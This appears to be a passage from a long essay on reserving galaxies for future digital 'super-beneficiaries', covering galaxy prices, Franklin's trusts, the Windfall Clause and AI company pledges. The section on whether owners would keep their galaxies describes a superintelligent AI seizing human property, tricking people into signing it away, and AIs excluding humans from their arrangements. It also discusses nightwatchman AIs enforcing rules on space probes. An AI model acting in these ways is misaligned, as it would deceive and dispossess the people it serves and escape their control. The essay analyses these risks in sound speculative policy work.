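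The second remedy is to allocate, for now, only the space within 1,000 light years of Earth. A later competition or civic process would assign the next 1,000 light years, and so on. The first round would cover far less than a thousandth of the Milky Way's stars and leave every other galaxy unallocated.

This remedy is much better for super-beneficiaries than the other one, because they would have time to come into existence and each round would give people another chance to include them. But the rounds might favour whoever had gained the most power in earlier ones. A commenter also pointed out that people could win by copying themselves. The critic suggested counting copies as one person. This resembles Shulman and Bostrom's rule for votes and has the same drawback for super-beneficiaries who are copies of one another.

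Neither remedy reserves anything for beings who don't exist. The critic is mainly concerned with equality among existing people, and an equal division among them could still leave super-beneficiaries with nothing.

### What a galaxy might cost

If people could buy and sell galaxies, altruists might not need anyone's approval to get some. The researcher Thomas Kwa estimated, with low confidence, that an average galaxy would cost the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today.

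For the upper figure, Kwa assumed that all the galaxies together would be worth as much as all the world's assets, about $500 trillion. Dividing that by 20 billion galaxies gives a price of $25,000 per galaxy. Counting only the $260 trillion that people can readily invest gives $13,000.

Kwa based the lower figure, $250 per galaxy, on politics. He expected that if all the galaxies together sold for less than about 1% of the world's assets ($5 trillion out of $500 trillion), some later government would call the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the owners' probes. He expected the true price to lie between the two figures because people differ so much in how they value distant places. Some would want a galaxy ten billion light years away almost as much as a near one, while people who wanted a traditional life on Earth would want neither.

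| | At $250 per galaxy | At $25,000 per galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| What a $1 billion fund would buy | 4 million galaxies | 40,000 galaxies |
| Share of the accessible universe | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| Cost of 200 million galaxies | $50 billion | $5 trillion |
| Cost of 99.99% of all galaxies | $5 trillion | $500 trillion |

At the lower price, a $1 billion fund could buy twice as many galaxies as humans would keep under policy C. The 200 million galaxies in the third row, which the altruists buy in the example of moral trade, would cost about as much as billionaires now give to charity in a year. But large purchases would push up the price, so nobody could buy 99.99% of the universe for $5 trillion, and private buyers could not afford policy C even on Kwa's cheapest estimate.

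A low price would make a later government more likely to reverse the sale. If the fund paid $250 per galaxy and had a 99% chance of losing them all, it would keep 40,000 on average, the same number as if it had paid $25,000 per galaxy with no risk of losing them.

The estimate also assumes that the fund grows as fast as the world's wealth until the auction. If its annual growth rate were one percentage point lower, it would buy less than 40% as many galaxies after a century. Kwa thought his conclusion would fail if most people couldn't invest in assets that grow at the average rate, in which case the very rich or AIs might own nearly everything.

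One commenter estimated that a millionth of the accessible universe would cost about $20 million, or $1,000 per galaxy. They thought that some donations available now do 100 times as much good as saving up for galaxies, even for altruists who care about total welfare. Before anyone could auction galaxies, Article II would have to change or countries would have to stop obeying it.

### Whether owners would keep their galaxies

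Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell argue that investors could end up owning galaxies. *Dos Capital*, a response, lists the assumptions behind their argument: governments never redistribute much wealth, humans keep making sensible investments in a world of minds far more capable than theirs, and everyone respects private property indefinitely, however much one person owns.

The AI researcher Simon Lermen thinks the last assumption is almost certainly false. Property rights are entries in government databases that hold only because somebody powerful enforces them. A superintelligent AI would be more powerful than any government. Lermen compares human owners to the Aztecs, who were very rich but couldn't stop the Spanish from taking their gold.

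Lermen considers several ways human property might survive and rejects each. An AI that nominally respected contracts could trick people into signing everything away. Several AIs might respect one another's property, as countries do, but they would have no reason to include humans in the arrangement. And an AI that cared about humanity wouldn't necessarily preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over.

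Alexander replied that AI companies might instead succeed in making AIs that follow instructions and obey the law. The people in charge would then mostly be rich and have little reason or time to replace the existing economic system, so money could keep its value. A commenter answered that current AIs don't reliably follow instructions even on programming tasks. Alexander agreed but thought that if humanity survives, it will be because someone has fixed this.

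Lermen's argument is a strong reason not to treat a deed to a galaxy as a safe investment. It is a weaker reason to prefer other ways of helping super-beneficiaries over buying galaxies for them, because a hostile AI that seized everything would also ignore treaties, taxes, public offices and reserves. If a benevolent AI redistributed everything, super-beneficiaries might get a large share whether or not anyone had bought galaxies for them.

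A fund therefore matters mainly if the existing order survives. If the chance of that is 10%, a $1 billion fund could keep between 4,000 and 400,000 galaxies on average.

### Settlers who care only about speed

Buyers and treaty members might also lose their galaxies to whoever got there first. Settlers who cared only about expanding could use up whole star systems to travel slightly faster, which the economist Robin Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons. If caring about welfare slowed settlers down, the fastest groups, which cared least about it, might end up with nearly everything.

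Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that caring about welfare would put a civilisation at almost no disadvantage in spreading through space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations starting to spread at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as they can. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy, spreading at nearly the greatest possible speed until they reach the furthest galaxies, and only then start creating welfare.

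The Eudaimonians' ships would differ from the Locusts' only in carrying extra instructions to create welfare later. Any ship that can build new ships at its destination needs an AI, maps and a huge library of technical knowledge. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to the stored data and slow the ship by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light year, or less than four days of travel. Random differences, such as collisions with dust or the distances between stars, would matter far more.

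The accessible universe is finite, and the volume a ship can reach scales with the cube of its speed. A ship that is a trillionth slower therefore loses only about three trillionths of the galaxies, which is less than a tenth of one galaxy out of 20 billion. If the universe were infinite and didn't expand, even that difference in speed would eventually matter, because the Locusts could surround the Eudaimonians and take everything beyond them.

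The instructions would also have to survive billions of years of copying. Shulman thought computers could do this by comparing several copies and correcting errors, which living things do much less well. The Eudaimonians could also tell the ships to follow orders that arrived later. People who didn't yet know which beings were super-beneficiaries could therefore send the ships first and the answer afterwards, as long as the answer left in time to catch up with them.

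Hanson agreed that the strategy would work for patient settlers, but thought it needed a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human who has it. Another commenter worried that settlers might have to spend all their resources defending what they held. Shulman replied that distances between stars are large, and that a civilisation facing attack could at least use its resources quickly instead of saving them for trillions of years.

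Shulman's argument shows that kindness doesn't put settlers at a great disadvantage, but it doesn't extend to settlers who leave late. His two civilisations start from different places, so each reaches the galaxies on its own side first. Two groups starting from Earth would race to the same galaxies, and if their ships were equally fast, the group that left a year earlier would reach nearly all of them first. A country that waited for international agreement while a rival launched would lose far more than it would by adding instructions about welfare.

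Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a way to prevent such races. Every ship leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, which would remain more powerful than anyone in the new settlement. It would protect property, enforce limits on racing, and stop anyone from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. No ship could leave the settlement without a copy of it. The AI Futures Project's supplement briefly suggests something similar, but only to stop settlers from seizing others' resources.

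Forethought argues that punishment would come too late, since nearby galaxies might not hear about a crime for millions of years. The same delay makes trade between galaxies risky. Suppose someone on Earth agrees to create hedonium if a partner in Andromeda runs copies of that person. If the partner cheats, the person on Earth might find out only after keeping their side of the bargain for two million years. From a distance, a computer running hedonium may also look like one running copies of a person. A nightwatchman could inspect the computers and enforce the contract on the spot.

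A nightwatchman could protect a reserve by keeping other settlers out, checking that the energy went to super-beneficiaries, and stopping anyone from making dolorium to extort resources. Forethought suggests that it might also collect taxes for moral public goods. But it would enforce whatever rules people gave it, so if the rules gave every galaxy to human owners, it would protect those owners against super-beneficiaries just as reliably. Legitimate authorities could update the rules later, for example after a vote.

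Forethought acknowledges that identical nightwatchmen could all have the same fault, and that bad rules might be very hard to change. It would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once all reachable stars are settled and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. After that, super-beneficiaries already living in a reserve could look after themselves, but an empty reserve would be unprotected.

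## Trusts, pledges and profit caps

A reserve in space would need governments to agree, but anyone can promise their own money in advance. In June 1789, ten months before he died, Benjamin Franklin added a codicil to his will that left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. He wanted the cities to lend the money out and let it grow for 200 years.

### Franklin's two trusts

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960) sets out the terms of Franklin's £1,000 bequest to Boston. The managers had to lend the money at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship in the town and had two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan. Franklin calculated that the £1,000 would become £131,000 in a century. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works, such as bridges or baths, and lend the remaining £31,000 for another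 hundred years. At the end, the city and the state would share just over £4 million, and Franklin left its use to them, writing that he did not presume "to carry my Views farther".

The arithmetic was right, but the fund ran short of borrowers. Formal apprenticeships had become rare, and young men had trouble finding guarantors. By 1836 craftsmen had borrowed less than 6% of the fund, and the managers kept most of the money with an insurance company instead. Boston made its last loan to a craftsman in about 1886.

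The table converts Franklin's pounds into dollars at the rate Boston received in 1791. The final sum comes from a later case with the same name, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993).

| Boston's fund | Franklin's projection | Actual sum |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $4,444 | $4,444 |
| After the first century | $582,000 | $431,000 |
| Left after spending on public works | $138,000 | $102,000 |
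| After the second century | $18 million | $4.6 million |

In its second century the fund grew by about 4% a year instead of 5%, which over a hundred years makes the final sum more than 60% smaller. American prices also rose roughly fifteenfold in that time, so the money only about tripled in real terms. Philadelphia, which started with the same amount, ended with about $2 million. Billy Penn (2023) attributes the gap between the two funds to different management.

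Franklin's descendants tried to get the money early by suing in Philadelphia, arguing that the fund couldn't legally accumulate for so long and that the money was therefore theirs. In *Franklin's Estate* (1892), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania dismissed the case without deciding whether the trust was legal. It held that a city couldn't act as a trustee for private heirs, so the court the heirs had chosen had no jurisdiction.

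In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature tried to end the Boston trust and give the money to a technical school that the managers had founded with the first century's payout. The school needed funds, and legislators wanted more technicians after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Boston's council and mayor agreed to the plan, but the court refused because it found in Franklin's codicil "an intent to provide substantial gifts to future generations in the two cities". That purpose remained even though the loans had stopped, and the consent of the present city and state made no difference. In 1977 legislators proposed promising the money to Boston University, and the court advised that this would be unconstitutional.

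After the 200 years ended, the fund's managers asked the court who should get the money. The school claimed it and lost. Nealon (1993) reported in the Boston Globe that the state was due about three quarters and the city the rest. But according to a note on an online copy of the article, a dean at the school later said that the legislature had passed a law giving the school the money anyway. The courts had protected the fund from the legislature while the trust lasted, but politicians could decide who got the money once it ended.

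### How long a trust can last

Franklin's plan could run for 200 years because it was charitable. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a private gift is void if the recipient's right to it could still be uncertain 21 years after everyone alive at the time of the gift has died. Someone who leaves a house to "my first descendant to visit Mars" breaks the rule, since that descendant might be born centuries from now. The rule reflects courts' reluctance to let the dead control property, though many American states have relaxed or abolished it.

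Charitable trusts are largely exempt from the rule against perpetuities. In *City of Boston v. Doyle* (1903), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that Franklin's gift was a public charity and noted that he meant young men to start benefiting within a year of his death. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania (1937) reported that a judge had ruled the trust in Mary Stephan's will void under the rule because the camp and memorial she wanted to support had no religious, charitable, literary or scientific use.

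*Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867) shows what courts do when a charity's purpose disappears. Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery, $2,000 to help people who had escaped from it, and $5,000 to campaign for laws giving women equal rights. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery before the judges decided whether the gifts were valid.

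The judges applied a doctrine called cy pres, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". It lets a court redirect a charitable gift whose original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal. The judges sent the $10,000 to an association that educated freed people, and the $2,000 to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped slavery. They rejected the gift for women's rights because they held that paying for a change in the law was not charity.

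Courts are much less willing to redirect money just because it could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left oil shares to help people in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States. The shares turned out to be worth far more than expected, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but in 1986 it failed to get permission. The same reluctance would protect a trust for super-beneficiaries from trustees who preferred human causes. It would also keep money going to the wrong beings if the founder had named them in the deed and later research pointed to others.

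### Whether a trust could name super-beneficiaries

A private trust for super-beneficiaries would almost certainly fail, because they aren't legal persons, nobody can identify them, and they might not exist until long after the perpetuity period ends.

A charitable trust has better prospects. The judges in Jackson's case defined charity as a gift for the benefit of "an indefinite number of persons", which covers future humans but may not cover software. But courts have long accepted charities that protect animals, sometimes reasoning that kindness to animals improves people. A judge could reason similarly about digital minds, though none seems to have considered the question yet.

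When a charity starts could also matter. In 1884 lawyers argued before the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania that a charity that starts at once is different from one that comes into existence only after the perpetuity period. A founder could avoid the problem by giving the trustees something useful to do immediately, as Franklin did. They might first pay for research into which minds can have welfare, then help digital minds as companies create them, and support super-beneficiaries when that becomes possible. American charities can do only limited lobbying, so the trustees would have to be careful about campaigning for a law that reserved galaxies.

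The other option is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries. The traditional objection is that nobody can sue trustees who ignore the goal. The attorney general can sue if the trust is charitable. Delaware and some other states now also allow noncharitable purpose trusts, and the founder can name someone to enforce them. A noncharitable trust is probably the simplest way to name super-beneficiaries lawfully, because nobody would have to prove that they are persons or that creating them is charitable. But it wouldn't get a charity's tax advantages, and it would depend on its enforcer.

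Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has a purpose trust of its own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect a majority of its board. They are supposed to help the company balance profit with its stated purpose of developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company and some groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust, but humanity can't. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trustees. A trust for super-beneficiaries would offer little protection if it gave similar powers to people who wanted its galaxies.

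### Saving until there is someone to help

Franklin invested money so that later donors could give away more, which some people in effective altruism now call patient philanthropy. At a real return of 5%, a fund grows about 131-fold in a century (1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131), so $1 billion becomes about $131 billion.

However, how many galaxies the fund could buy depends on its share of the world's wealth. If everyone else's wealth grows by 3% a year, it multiplies by 19 in the same century, and the fund's share grows about sevenfold. If everyone else's wealth also grows by 5%, the fund's share stays the same, and the only benefit of waiting is time to learn.

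The fund also has to survive. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a government confiscates it, managers steal it or trustees abandon its purpose. It would have a 13% chance of lasting a century, and its expected size would be 17 times the original instead of 131 times. If everyone else's wealth grew at 3% a year, the fund's expected share of total wealth would be slightly smaller than at the start.

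Franklin's trusts survived lawsuits and hostile bills, which suggests that the yearly risk can be well below 2%. But they are famous partly because they lasted, and nobody has counted the similar funds that failed. They also had a powerful intended recipient in Massachusetts, which opposed the school's claim in 1993 to defend money it expected to receive, while super-beneficiaries couldn't defend their share in court.

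Trustees can also change a fund's purpose gradually. By the end of Boston's trust, about three quarters of the money was out on loan, and recent borrowers had been medical students, which was a sensible update to a plan for apprentices. Trustees for super-beneficiaries might start by funding research on AI welfare, move on to making AI assistants more comfortable, and end up paying for assistants that make their owners happier. Each step could seem reasonable, and nobody would lose anything they knew they were owed.

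A fund could also grow as planned but become available too late. If its founder locked it until 2126 and governments divided up the galaxies in 2070, there might be nothing left to buy. Franklin could use fixed dates because he expected Boston to still exist when the money was released. Trustees for super-beneficiaries would need permission to spend as soon as someone seriously proposed dividing up space.

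A trust can pay out on time and still provide too little money. When Franklin's trust matured, Massachusetts had a two-year budget deficit of nearly $1 billion, according to the book chapter *Bicentennial*. The whole Boston fund would have covered less than half a percent of the deficit.

### Windfalls from AI

Advocates could try to get a share of the fortunes that AI might produce, rather than wait a century for compound interest. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, working with the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to donate part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large as a share of the world economy.

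Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year and a company promises 20% of any profits above 1% of that, or $1.2 trillion. It would owe nothing on profits of $1 trillion and $160 billion on profits of $2 trillion. The promise has a low expected cost because most companies will never come near the threshold. But a company that owed the money would be among the most powerful organisations in history, and a court might struggle to make it pay.

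OpenAI had already built a similar idea into its structure. When the nonprofit set up a for-profit company in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. The company's restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The nonprofit instead got shares worth about $130 billion (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). That was about 26% of the company, which was valued at $500 billion. The nonprofit will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

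A simplified example shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Suppose that all the investors together had put in $10 billion under a cap of 100 times, and that nobody else had a claim on the returns:

| Total returns | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus any extra shares |

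The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is merely very successful, but worse if OpenAI becomes rich enough to help decide who owns the galaxies. The cap was meant for the second case, which also matters most to super-beneficiaries.

OpenAI negotiated its restructuring for about a year with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but under pressure from the two offices it agreed that the nonprofit would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. An official representative thus won a concession for people who took no part in the negotiations, but the commitments that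 Delaware announced did not include keeping the profit cap.

The investors also had leverage, since SoftBank could have cut its planned $30 billion investment by $10 billion if the company hadn't changed its structure. Franklin was dead and couldn't renegotiate his terms, and the court wouldn't let the city and state waive them. OpenAI's cap was easier to change because the people it restricted were alive, needed money and could bargain with the officials who had to approve the change.

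### The promises at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which made the pledges worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). At the lowest estimate of what a galaxy might cost, that would buy about 450 million galaxies.

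The pledges aren't legally binding, though. The company describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much each time, or to whom. They may be unable to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the flotation. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help to control the founders' block of votes. Founders could therefore keep the pledge without giving up power over the company, which removes one reason to break it.

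Similar pledges have a doubtful record. Bill Gates and Warren Buffett helped to found the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to critics, most signatories haven't yet followed through. Some may still do so in their wills, but a pledge with no deadline is hard to enforce because it is hard to say that anyone has broken it.

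Separately, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares, worth about $70 billion at the flotation price. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions and bring the stake to about 15%.

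This is similar to a Windfall Clause, because the public's share grows with the company's success. But the board decides whether to make each addition, and Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a company, not an independent charity. Anthropic chose this form to keep its options open, and suggests using the money for large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose out to AI.

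The most secure money may come from Anthropic's employees. About half of them take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to donate. Some of these shares are in donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can't take money back but which have no deadline for giving it away. An employee who cared about super-beneficiaries could leave a gift in such an account for decades. The gift would eventually have to go to a recognised charity, so somebody would still need to set up one for super-beneficiaries.

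### When a promise should expire

Beings without advocates need promises that hold even when nobody objects to breaking them. But nobody yet knows which beings these are, and a mistake in an unbreakable promise would be permanent. For example, an AI might enforce a law giving ten billion galaxies to minds that turn out to feel nothing, which would waste the galaxies, or to minds that turn out to suffer, which would be worse than making no promise.

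An AI that enforced Franklin's terms literally would have stopped the legislature from interfering with the fund in 1958, but it would also have kept looking for married apprentices under 25 to lend to. An AI that followed the terms' purpose, as the Massachusetts judges tried to, could adapt better. But the outcome would then depend on how the AI understood that purpose, and super-beneficiaries might never get another chance to make their case.

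Less than three months after Franklin signed his codicil, Thomas Jefferson defended the opposite principle in a letter to James Madison. He argued that laws should expire after 19 years because the earth "belongs always to the living generation". Forethought thinks expiry dates are especially suitable where people don't yet know enough, as with the use of resources in space. But Jefferson's reasoning doesn't protect beings who aren't alive yet, because it would leave each generation free to take back whatever the last had set aside for them.

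Frequent renewal votes would endanger a reserve even if most people were sympathetic. If a reserve needed a new vote every 20 years and had a 90% chance of winning each one, it would have a 35% chance of lasting 200 years and a 0.5% chance of lasting 1,000.

Expiry dates can make an agreement easier to reach, though. The countries that built Intelsat, the first worldwide network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Forethought thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Governments that would refuse to give up half the universe permanently might agree to leave it alone for 20 years.

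The consequences of such an agreement expiring are therefore crucial. If a ban on claiming galaxies expires, whoever has the fastest ships can take them, whereas a galaxy granted to a group can return to the reserve without loss when the grant expires. So the law could make the reserve hard to abolish and every grant from it temporary.

Temporary grants would work only while the galaxies were empty. Once a trillion happy minds lived in one, taking it back could mean killing them or leaving them with nowhere to live. Filling a galaxy therefore needs more caution than reserving it. Guardians could begin with a few galaxies near enough to inspect, and make it easy to stop new settlement but hard to remove a galaxy from the reserve. People who wanted the space for themselves would then gain nothing by raising false alarms about the beings due to live there.

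This compromise still decides in advance that humans can't have the reserved galaxies. Anyone who thinks the best use of a galaxy is to fill it with people would regard that as a permanent mistake. A law could allow for the possibility that they are right by releasing part of the reserve if large majorities voted for it twice, a century apart.

Leaving the use open is also risky. When Franklin's trust ended, Boston and Massachusetts were free to choose how to use the money, and legislators apparently gave it to the school they had been trying to help since 1958. That was a good cause, and Franklin might well have approved, but future guardians with the same freedom could decide that the best beneficiaries were their own descendants. The deed could require them to choose beings who get more welfare from the same resources than humans do, but someone would still have to decide how to measure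 welfare.

Governments could also agree now to a reserve that takes effect later. Forethought suggests that rules for space might start to apply only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Today's governments would give up almost nothing by agreeing to this, which is a good reason to ask them soon. As with the Windfall Clause, no one would know whether the promise would be kept until keeping it meant giving up a lot.
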